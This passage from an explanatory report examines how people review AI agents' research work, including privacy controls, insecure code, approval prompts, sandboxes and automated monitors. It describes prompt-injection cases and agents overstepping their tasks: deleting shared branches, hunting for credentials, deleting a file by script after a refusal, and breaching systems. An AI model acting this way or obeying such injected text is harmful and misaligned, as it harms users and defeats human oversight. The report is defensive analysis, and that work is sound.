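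A guide from ADRN, a British network for research on administrative records, refers to many years of experience "with very few problems". This suggests that few leaks were noticed. But a neighbour who learns something private by subtracting one table from another has no reason to report it, so the absence of complaints is weak evidence that few unsafe tables passed review.

OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* reports that about 30% of rejections are for unrounded counts, 25% for missing context and 20% for low counts that researchers should have removed. Checkers clearly catch errors, including ones made by people trained in disclosure control. But these percentages cover only the problems they found, and the number they missed is unknown.

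The reviews are also quick. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports that checkers timed 75 reviews, and about 55% took less than ten minutes. The median request had five files, so a ten-minute review would allow about two minutes per file. That may be enough time to check a simple table of rounded counts, but it isn't enough to search for earlier tables that overlap with it.

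A second checker helps most when the two checkers make different mistakes. If each independently missed 30% of unsafe files, both would miss only 9%. But two checkers who haven't seen the first depression table will both find nothing wrong with the second. OpenSAFELY already records two independent verdicts on each file, so measuring some of this would take little extra work. It could publish how often the verdicts differ, and occasionally add a file with a known problem to see whether the checkers find it.

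### Protection that doesn't depend on attention

Some measures protect patients even when nobody is paying attention. Each of them covers only some of the ways in which data get out:

| Measure | Pasting into an outside model | Agent opening too many files | Release of a trained model | Published tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output checking | Too late | Too late | Can catch hidden data | Can catch unsafe tables |
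| Local model | Prevents it if staff use only that model | Keeps the files inside the hospital | No protection | No protection |
| Access limits | Prevent it if they block outside services | Prevent it | Limit what the model can learn | Limit what tables can include |
| Differential privacy | No protection | No protection | Limits what the model reveals about one person | Limits what tables reveal about one person |

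A local model runs on the hospital's own machines, so the notes don't have to go to another company. Hosseini and colleagues point out that running one requires technical staff, computing power and maintenance, which can cancel out the savings from using AI. A hospital that can afford only a small model may gain privacy but reach more wrong conclusions, since the smallest models did worst in the labelling tests by Baumann and colleagues.

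Access limits determine what a person or an agent can open. The hospital could copy the 10,000 notes into a separate folder, remove the names, and give the agent a login that works only there, so that it can't open the psychiatric letters. The main drawback is inconvenience, because an agent with no internet access can't search the literature or download software, and someone has to add any other file it needs.

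Researchers can also work without seeing any patient records. In the Czech system, they write and test their code on artificial data, and authorised staff run the finished code on the real records. An agent could work in the same way, so mistakes it made while writing and testing code wouldn't expose real patients' data. This would suit the regression in the clinic study but not the labelling, since a model can't label a note without reading it.

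The DataSHIELD system lets researchers send commands to a dataset and receive only summaries. It still has to guard against differencing, in which an analyst could compare summaries of the dataset with and without one row to infer that row's values. *dstidyverse*, a paper on an extension to the system, reports that the extension blocks every function that isn't on an approved list.

### Differential privacy

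Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any published result can depend on one person's data. A procedure M is differentially private with privacy parameter ε (epsilon) if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set of possible results S and every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε at 0.5, no result can be more than about 1.65 times as likely with the beekeeper's data as without them. This holds whatever her neighbours already know about her.

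The procedure does this by adding random noise. For a simple count, a standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero, and sets the standard deviation to √2/ε. When ε is 0.5, that is about 2.8 patients. If the hospital adds separate noise to the depression counts of 12 and 11, the difference between the noisy counts has a standard deviation of four patients, so subtracting one from the other no longer reveals whether the beekeeper has had depression.

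The same error reduces accuracy more in a smaller group. Among the 5,000 patients on the new drug, an error of 2.8 patients changes the dizziness rate by less than 0.06 percentage points, which hardly matters. Among the 41 patients at the small clinic, it changes the depression rate by about seven percentage points.

Each further result also weakens the protection. In the simplest accounting, the ε values add up, so two counts at 0.5 each total 1.0, and the limit rises from 1.65 to about 2.7. To publish 100 overlapping counts and keep the total at 0.5, the hospital would have to give each count an ε of only 0.005. The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 283 patients, or nearly six percentage points of the dizziness rate among 5,000 people. That is as large as the false difference that the biased labels produced between the two drugs.

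Unlike output checking, this method protects against comparisons that nobody has thought of, including comparisons with future tables, as long as the hospital keeps track of the total. People still have to choose the total, which means deciding how much accuracy to give up for privacy.

Developers can also train a model with differential privacy, which limits each patient's influence on the model and adds noise during training. This makes the model less likely to memorise the beekeeper's note. But noise that hides one patient can also hide wording that appears in only a few patients' notes, so the model might get worse at recognising unusual descriptions of dizziness.

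Adding random noise to statistics doesn't protect a patient if the drafting agent copies a sentence from their notes into the paper. Before the hospital releases the draft, someone who knows what the patient's neighbours know still has to check it for details that could identify the patient.

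## Security errors

Reading the draft is the last chance to keep the beekeeper out of the clinic study's paper, but it comes too late to stop most security errors, which happen while the agent is working and may leave no trace in the paper. A research agent usually runs commands with the permissions of the person who started it, so if the hospital's statistician can delete the clinic notes, her agent can too.

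### Unsafe code

Code can give correct results and still be vulnerable to attack. Suppose the hospital team has the agent build a web page where other hospitals can search the labels. The page would pass ordinary tests, which search for drug names, but it pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. A visitor who types part of a command instead could read or erase the whole table. This attack is called SQL injection. To prevent it, a reviewer has to see the faulty line before the page goes online and know why it is dangerous.

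*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022) is the best-known experiment on whether AI help makes security errors more common, though the model it tested is now several generations old. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues randomly assigned 47 people, most of them students, to do five programming tasks with or without an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Each task was easy to solve in an insecure way. On four of the five, people with the assistant wrote secure solutions less often. On the database task, 36% of them left their code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without the assistant. On every task, people with the assistant also rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than the others rated theirs.

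Only 14 people worked without the assistant, so the 7% is one person. When Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and adjusted for experience, the difference in security fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

Other experiments have given mixed results. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites one by Sandoval and colleagues with 58 students, in which those with a Codex assistant made at most 10% more critical security errors than those without it. In another, by Asare and colleagues, GitHub's assistant Copilot improved security only on the more complex problems. Mousavi and colleagues had 44 professional developers do one task with Copilot and another without it. Copilot helped them write working code but made no significant difference to security. Although the developers knew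 that the researchers would judge security, only two mentioned it in their instructions to Copilot, and many did not realise that their finished code was insecure.

That version of Copilot ran on GPT-4o, so these results are weak evidence about the code agents write now. They are better evidence about reviewers, who can miss a security hole in code they have just worked on.

### Unsafe packages

Malicious code in a software package can run as soon as the agent installs or builds it, so a reviewer has to judge the package before then, usually from its name alone. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a security researcher's finding that AI assistants invent package names. An attacker can register one of those names for a malicious package and wait for someone to install it.

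A command can trigger an attack from a malicious package without mentioning the package. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds a program containing such a package. The approval prompt shows a routine build command, but a hidden script reads the user's login key and changes her computer's settings. To refuse the command because it is dangerous, she would have to know what every package in the program does. A hospital could more easily restrict the agent to installing packages that its security staff have already checked.

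### Deleted and altered data

Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. In 207 of them, someone had suffered harm or demonstrated an attack. Overwriting or otherwise changing files was the most common problem (44%), followed by deletion (39%) and leaks of passwords and other secrets (17%). One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory.

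In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Some loss was permanent in 40% of the cases where the outcome was known. People rarely write public reports about uneventful sessions, so these figures show what happens when agents misuse files but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

In research, altered data can do more damage than deleted data. If an AI agent erased a study's clinic notes, the team would notice within minutes, but if it replaced 200 missing ages with plausible ones, the regression would still run and the paper would look better than before. A reviewer would have to compare the data with an untouched copy before trusting the analysis. She could use a program for this, since it can detect a change to a single character.

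### Instructions hidden in papers and files

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints from 14 institutions contained hidden prompts asking AI systems for favourable reviews. Some of the prompts were in white text or tiny type, so a person reading the page would see nothing unusual. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

The International Conference on Machine Learning had banned reviewers from writing reviews with language models, but it still considered hiding a prompt in a paper to get a favourable review scientific misconduct. It accepted hidden prompts meant to detect reviewers who used language models.

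Prompts hidden in a paper don't affect a reviewer who reads it herself, but she is unlikely to notice them unless she checks the file's raw text, ideally before anyone gives the file to an AI system. A journal could automatically extract the text of each submission and look for passages that aren't visible on the page.

Hidden instructions can do more damage when the AI reading them can also take actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks for permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the user can catch the problem before the file is sent only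 if she knows what it contains and remembers what she originally allowed.

### Agents that exceed their task

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker, by trying too hard to finish its job. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a project), and the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server. Another agent got a login error and searched the computer for other credentials.

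Each of these steps looks like ordinary problem-solving, so a reviewer can tell that one goes too far only if she sees it next to the original request before it takes effect.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Oversight came too late to prevent the intrusions. OpenAI likewise shut down its training service only after agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Review worked better in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, where a software maintainer refused malicious code before it became part of the software, but one refusal can't show how often maintainers would catch such code.

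### How approval becomes a habit

Approval prompts are supposed to let a person check a command an AI agent proposes before it runs. The person can allow the command once, refuse it or, in many programs, allow all similar commands from then on. Nearly every command is harmless, so by the hundredth prompt the person may approve one before reading all of it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show that users miss dangerous commands, since most commands deserve approval. But the company also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

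The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a scientist with irreplaceable data. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been people who click quickly, so fatigue may explain only part of the fall. Anthropic sells the product and used the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. Even so, 910 of 1,053 people approved a command that should have alarmed them.

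People did much better in a timed browser game where they approved or denied an agent's commands. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* covers more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one to delete everything on the computer, and 35.0% of commands that went beyond the task, such as opening a file of saved credentials. The threat they missed most often, 64.7% of the time, was a familiar-looking command that ran a script from another file, even though the game displayed the script just above the prompt, including the part that sent data to an outside address.

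Players also raised many false alarms. In 45% of cases, for example, they blocked a command that cleared a folder of temporary files. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, far more than in real work. The game's author says it is not an academic study. Anthropic's testers met only one planted threat in a session and caught a much smaller share of threats than the players did. This fits the idea that people pay less attention when errors are rare, but the commands, the people and the time pressure also differed.

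### What the prompt leaves out

Even a careful person can't judge what the prompt doesn't show. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. To test the effect of showing more, Hossain and colleagues gave each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt and had them judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

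| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

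Most of the improvement came from giving users more information. The benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, stating the consequence cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a cut of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The analysis was not preregistered, and only 20 users saw each kind of prompt. With the best prompt, users still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

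Developers who review code carefully aren't necessarily careful when approving an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, which is not a significant difference. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who knew of none (43%). These figures are self-reported, but few people would have a reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

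Refusing an agent's command may not prevent the action. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach. For example, if a reviewer refuses a command to delete a file, the agent can write a short program that deletes it.

Reviewers can catch security errors when the danger is visible in what they read. *VerificAgent* (2025) tested an agent that keeps a written memory of instructions for future tasks. In 60 trials, the researchers tried to add harmful instructions, such as never asking permission before deleting old versions of files. Thirteen got past two automated checks, and human reviewers removed all 13. The test was small, and the reviewers' job was easier than with most approval prompts because they could recognise a bad instruction from its wording, without knowing what another file contained.

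### Limits that hold when nobody is looking

A research group can also restrict what a command is able to do, so that a careless approval causes less damage. The main limits protect against different failures:

| Limit | What it does | What it doesn't protect |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment | Keeps commands away from outside files and networks | Anything inside the environment |
| Minimum permissions | Give the agent only the access its task needs | Anything the agent has permission to change or send |
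| Backups | Let the group restore lost or altered files | Secrets that have already leaked |
| Version control | Records changes to files so that people can compare and reverse them | Files it doesn't track |

An isolated environment, or sandbox, also reduces the number of decisions people have to make. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted a person, but a second AI agent reviewed them instead, approving 713 and rejecting seven. The coding agent found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

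Sandboxes can block legitimate work, such as running tests or using a graphics processor, and Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests to work outside the sandbox lead people to turn it off. An agent can also damage files inside the sandbox, so it could destroy the clinic notes if the only copy is there.

Minimum permissions would solve that problem. The hospital could let the agent read the notes but not change them, and have it save its labels in a separate folder. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform with a similar division. Its agents can freely edit files in the user's project folders, but need confirmation to write elsewhere in the user's home directory or to submit a computing job. One reason is that an agent able to edit its own settings file could change its permissions.

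Backups are useful only if the agent can't delete them too. The same applies to version control, which many research groups already use for code. Git, the most common system, keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent may be able to erase. It also doesn't track files outside the project or files the user has excluded, which are often the largest or most sensitive ones.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until a person accepts them. It also shows the agent which files each command has changed, so the agent can undo its mistakes. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes remained in the separate area, where a person could still reject them. The test did not measure whether people would do so. The system asks for permission before an agent opens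 sensitive files, such as those containing passwords, because reading a file cannot be undone.

### Automated approval

The second AI agent in OpenAI's example is a weaker kind of limit, since it makes judgements and can be wrong. An automated check of this kind still did far better than people in Anthropic's experiment, blocking 89% of the planted commands. The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, or about 5%, so a person clicking through the same prompts would have added very little to the check.

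The check did less well on real cases. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic tried it on 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and it missed 17% of them. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic advises against using the check in place of careful human review where mistakes could do serious damage. Trębacz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's version does not guarantee security either, and testers have misled it into approving commands.

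### What is left for people

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily approved overwriting the project's history. The user is the best judge of what she meant, so the agent should ask her when an action is hard to reverse and her instructions don't clearly cover it.

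In the clinic study, the statistician might have to decide whether to let the agent send a file outside the hospital, install a package that isn't on the approved list or replace the original data. If she gets three such requests in a week instead of 200 in an afternoon, she has time to open the file or call the security staff. She may also take the requests more seriously. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of its agent's plans and 3% of its individual permission requests, although people may have more reasons to disagree with a plan.

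People also have to choose the limits and check that they work. A sandbox can block internet access, but someone has to decide whether the study needs it, and a wrong setting can leave the connection open without anyone noticing. Before the agent starts, the hospital's security staff should try to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox, change a note using the agent's login, and restore a deleted file from the backup. The first two attempts should fail and the third should succeed.

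## Ways to make review catch more, and their cost

A research team can try to make review catch more errors by testing its reviewers, or by changing what they see, how they choose what to check and how many of them check it. Most of these methods have little evidence behind them, and nearly all take up reviewers' time.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Doctors who decide what a note means before seeing the model's label might be harder to mislead than those who see the label first. Making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's is a form of cognitive forcing. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested it on 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*.

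The participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system, which they were told had been 96% accurate in validation. Half of them saw the system's recommendation before they heard each recording. The others gave their own answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers made the system less accurate as the task went on. It was right about 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed a visual display from a different recording, as another sign that something was wrong.

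Accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten heart sounds to 58% on the last ten. People who judged before seeing the recommendation did no better overall, and they did worse on the last ten (52%, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation first). That gap is little more than one heart sound per person, with 24 people in each group. It is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but the trial gives no reason to think that judging first protects reviewers.

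The accuracy of the first, unaided answers did not fall significantly as the system got worse. In the last three blocks, the answers people gave with the system's help were less accurate than their unaided ones, so some physicians must have given up correct judgements. Physicians also became less confident in their first answers, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that they questioned themselves instead of the system. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable, though 18 said so when asked directly.

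Few real systems fail this abruptly, and a physician in a clinic would know more about the patient. Still, given this result, the hospital could save the doctor's first label and not let her revise it. If her label differs from the model's, a second doctor could read the note and decide between them without knowing which came from the model. The trial did not test this, but it would preserve the judgements that the physicians gave up.

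### Narrowing the choices

Another approach is to let the AI system rule out bad options and leave the rest to a person. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game in which a fire spreads across a grid of 100 squares and the player puts out one burning square at a time. An AI agent scored each burning square from 0 to 1. Apart from a small random adjustment, players could choose a square only if

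score ≥ best score − ε

ε (epsilon) ranges from 0, where the player can choose only the agent's top-ranked burning square, to 1, where the player can choose any burning square. With ε at about 0.1, players did roughly 30% better than people playing without help and 2% better than the agent alone, measured by how many squares caught fire.

The game removed the options that the agent rated clearly worse and let players choose among the rest, so players did not have to work out when to trust the agent. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, by contrast, people saw up to three suggestions however close or far apart these were, and corrected fewer of the model's errors than people without help. But Straitouri and colleagues tested only one toy game. Finding a good value for ε also took thousands of rounds that a computer could score immediately, and few research tasks can be repeated and scored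 that way.

Labelling is closer to the problem studied in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), which presents evidence that people can use lists of possible answers well. Conformal prediction builds lists that contain the right answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 95%.

That guarantee would not protect the clinic study. The labelling model is right about 95% of the notes, so a "list" containing only the model's own label would already meet it. The 500 failures could be the dizzy patients the model missed, 400 of them on the new drug, and the doctor would have no correct label to choose. Adding a "none of these" option would solve that, but it would also let the doctor overrule the AI system, which Straitouri and colleagues deliberately prevented. The method makes more sense where there are many plausible options, such as choosing one of 50 diagnosis codes.

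### Planting known errors

Few teams know their reviewers' catch rates. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, writes that "a review step that nobody has tested is a signature". He advises executives to plant known errors, measure how many the reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the machine must defer. Neely is a consultant giving an opinion and offers no data on how well this works.

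Suppose the doctor is about to check 500 labels. A colleague takes 20 other notes whose labels two other doctors have agreed on, reverses those labels and mixes the notes into the batch. The doctor corrects 12 of the 20, a catch rate of 60%. If she also corrects 15 of the model's own errors, the batch probably contained about 25 of them (15 ÷ 0.6), and about ten remain. The colleague then restores the 20 labels. If the doctor labels notes without seeing the model's answers, the colleague can instead mix in notes with known answers and count how many she labels correctly.

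Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the doctor's catch rate. After 12 catches, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, so the team can't tell whether it is above her break-even point of 57%. Even 120 catches out of 200 would leave a range of about 53% to 67%, which still includes the break-even point. A hospital would do better to plant a few errors every week and combine the results over a year.

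The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as the real ones. Almost any doctor would notice an "absent" label on a note containing "severe dizziness". The colleague could plant an "unsteady" error only by already knowing that the model gets that word wrong. A high catch rate is therefore weak evidence that the doctor would catch kinds of error nobody has thought of. Planting also makes errors more common, which may make the doctor more alert than usual.

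### Random audits

An audit sample is a random subset of outputs that people check in full. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes the scholar Price's proposal to audit medical AI products this way after they reach the market. The audits would partly replace constant supervision, because Price wants medical AI to depend less on overextended clinicians.

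If a fault affects a share r of the records and the reviewer has a catch rate of d, the chance that she checks n random records and finds no fault is

(1 − r × d)^n

For a fault in 1% of the clinic notes, that gives:

| Notes checked | Hours | Chance of finding no fault, if she catches every one she sees | The same chance, if she catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 37% | 55% |
| 300 | 15 | 5% | 16% |
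| 500 | 25 | 0.7% | 5% |

An audit of 100 notes that finds no instance of a fault is poor evidence that the fault is absent. To have a 95% chance of finding a fault that occurs in one note out of 1,000, a perfect reviewer would need to read about 3,000 notes, which takes 150 hours. If a single note out of 10,000 contains a disastrous fault, a sample of 300 will miss it 97% of the time.

Knowing where to look saves a lot of time. Suppose the fault is in 20% of the notes from one clinic, which supplied 5% of all the notes. It then affects 1% of the total, and the team must check 300 random notes to be fairly sure of finding it. If someone suspects that clinic, the team only needs to check 14 of its notes.

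If an audit finds faults, the team can either use a larger random sample to correct the total, as in the bias example, or fix the model and label everything again.

### Two independent reviewers

With two reviewers, a team can estimate how many errors both missed by using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. Ecologists mark the animals they catch, release them and count how many animals in a second catch are marked.

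Suppose two people check the agent's code separately. One finds 12 errors, the other finds ten, and six errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that she catches about half of all errors. Since she found ten, there are probably about 20:

estimated total = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

Together they found 16 different errors (12 + 10 − 6), so about four remain.

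With counts this small, one shared error more or less changes the estimate a lot. If the lists had shared five errors, the estimate would be 24 errors in total, with seven not yet found. If they had shared seven, it would be about 17, with two not yet found.

The method also assumes that one reviewer finding an error doesn't change the chance that the other finds it. Shared blind spots break this assumption. Suppose the code contains another ten errors that neither reviewer would recognise, because both learned statistics from the same course. Their lists would be unchanged, and the estimate would still be 20 when the true number is 30. The estimate would also be too low if the reviewers talked to each other or used the same AI assistant, because their lists would overlap more. If one reviewer specialises in databases and the other in statistics, the overlap may instead be so small that the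 estimate is too high, although such a pair would probably find more errors. The estimate is most useful as a warning. A small overlap between two reviewers with similar skills means that many errors probably remain, but a large overlap doesn't mean that few do.

### AI critics

An AI critic reads another system's work and flags possible problems for a person to judge. Suppose a critic goes through all 10,000 clinic notes, catches 60% of the 500 wrong labels and wrongly flags 3% of the 9,500 correct ones. It would flag 585 notes, and 300 of them would have wrong labels. The doctor could read the flagged notes in 29 hours. If she read 585 random notes instead, she would come across only about 29 errors. But the flagged notes are not a random sample, so she couldn't use them to estimate how many errors remain.

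The 60% is also optimistic if the critic and the labelling model tend to make the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues measured this as a correlation, where 0 means that two sources' mistakes are unrelated and 1 means that they get exactly the same questions wrong. The correlation was 0.60 between Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, compared with 0.41 between people and models. If two sources are each wrong on 35% of questions, a correlation of 0.60 means that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 74% of the time. That falls to about 62% with a correlation of 0.41, and to 35% if their mistakes are unrelated.

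A critic from a different company is therefore not an independent check, though it is probably better than another copy of the labelling model. A critic may do better than these correlations suggest, because finding a fault in a given answer can be easier than answering the question.

The person who judges the flags can also be misled. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people to answer difficult two-choice questions using a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong but gave them no overall advantage. In a second experiment, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

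Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which AI help had looked more promising, and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't. Likewise, a critic might be most useful to a doctor who knows something it doesn't, such as how her colleagues write. It might also help to show her the critic's evidence without its verdict. Shi and colleagues cite work by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw only the evidence it had found. In the clinic study, the critic could highlight "room spinning" in the note and leave the doctor to decide what it means.

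In *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) preregister a randomised trial with 50 students. It will test whether AI feedback helps people find major problems in research without raising more false concerns or anchoring them on the AI's mistakes. They have not yet reported any results.

### Viewing many papers at once

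A research agent can write papers faster than one person can review them. The Fully Automated Research System (FARS), built by Analemma Intelligence, started running on 12 February 2026 and produced more than 166 papers in about 417 hours (17 days). At five hours per paper, one person would need about 21 working weeks to review them.

Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, present a tool that charts a collection of AI-written papers. They tried it on the first 103 FARS papers. One chart places papers on similar topics close together, another shows which weaknesses often occur together, and a third plots each paper's novelty against its review score. Weak comparisons with existing methods, missing related work and limited statistical testing were more common in papers with low scores. If a hospital's agent had written 50 studies, charts like these could reveal a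 fault shared by many of them that would be hard to notice when reading one study at a time.

However, the charts depend on reviews by another AI system. If that system missed that an agent had treated 999 as an age, no chart would show the error, and the affected papers might look sound. Pal and Mueller suggest giving more attention to papers with borderline scores, which would make people less likely to open a faulty paper with a good score. The novelty measure is also crude, because it rates a paper as novel if its keywords are rare among the agent's other papers, even if scientists elsewhere have studied the topic for decades.

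Pal and Mueller acknowledge that errors in the papers and in the AI reviews may compound, and that domain experts have not yet evaluated the tool. They also didn't test whether people who use it find more errors, so for now it is a way to choose what to read first.

### How the workload grows

Checking AI output takes up some of the time that AI saves. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Among those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time on checking.

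Software companies have more detailed records of what happens when output grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The measure was the number of pull requests, proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review. By April 2026, the company had roughly met the goal. Total pull requests were 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

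The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. If these shares apply to the same months as the growth in volume, then for every 100 pull requests at the start:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
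| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

Human reviewers were therefore doing more work than before. But the typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, so most of the extra work was approving changes without comment. Nine times as many changes as before went through without human review. Over the same period, the share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

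The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or perhaps human comments had rarely prevented such failures. The measure may also be too coarse. He and colleagues say that it misses many defects and slow declines in quality, so they rule out only a sudden drop. The evidence also comes from a single company with unlimited access to AI tools.

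Some developers see human review as the obstacle. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes a rule against human code review from the instructions that the company StrongDM gives its agents. Other developers insist that people stay involved at every step. The paper also warns that a growing backlog can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews.

Research is riskier than software in that its errors may go unreported. A faulty program often crashes or annoys its users, and someone reports it. If the clinic study's finding that the new drug causes less dizziness is wrong, patients who get dizzy may assume they are unlucky.

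### Where to spend reviewers' time

He and colleagues treat the best way to allocate human attention as an open question, but they advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. A research team can make the same decision for each part of a study. As a rough guide, the benefit of an hour of review is

(p × d × H) ÷ t

where p is the chance of an error, d is the catch rate, H is the harm that catching the error now would prevent, and t is the number of hours the check takes. H is large when an error would hurt someone and nobody could undo it. If the team could easily fix the error later, H is small. A good automatic check lowers p before a person starts, so the reviewer's time is worth more elsewhere.

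Nobody can put exact numbers on all of this, least of all on the harm of exposing a patient's history. But the formula helps to put the tasks in order. Suppose the hospital has 20 reviewer hours for the clinic study:

| What could go wrong | Harm | Can people undo it? | Automatic check | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends notes outside the hospital | High | No | Access limits block it | 0.5, for exceptions |
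| The draft identifies a patient | High | No | None that is reliable | 1 |
| The labels are biased | High | Only partly, after publication | Partial | 15, for 300 random notes |
| The doctor's own labels are wrong | High | Only partly, after publication | None | 1, for 20 notes with known answers |
| The agent chose the most striking regression | High | Only partly, after publication | A program compares the log with the plan | 2 |
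| The code reads 999 as an age | Medium | Yes, by rerunning it | A test rejects ages over 120 | 0.5, to check the test |
| The draft contains clumsy sentences | Low | Yes | A grammar checker | 0 |

Here, three quarters of the time goes to the labels, because they determine the study's conclusion and no program can check them fully. Many teams would probably spend most of their time polishing the draft instead, because it is the part they can see. A program can still help the doctor choose which labels to check. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers monitor AI systems for shifts in how common a condition appears to be, overall and in particular groups of patients. If one clinic's dizziness rate dropped sharply when the model replaced human coders, the team could read more of that clinic's notes.

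The team can wait to check the regression until the labels are right, because correcting the labels means running the regression again.

Twenty hours of review is manageable for one study. If the agent produced ten such studies a month, the same checks would take 200 hours, which is more than a full-time reviewer works in a month. The hospital could hire another reviewer or have the agent run fewer studies.
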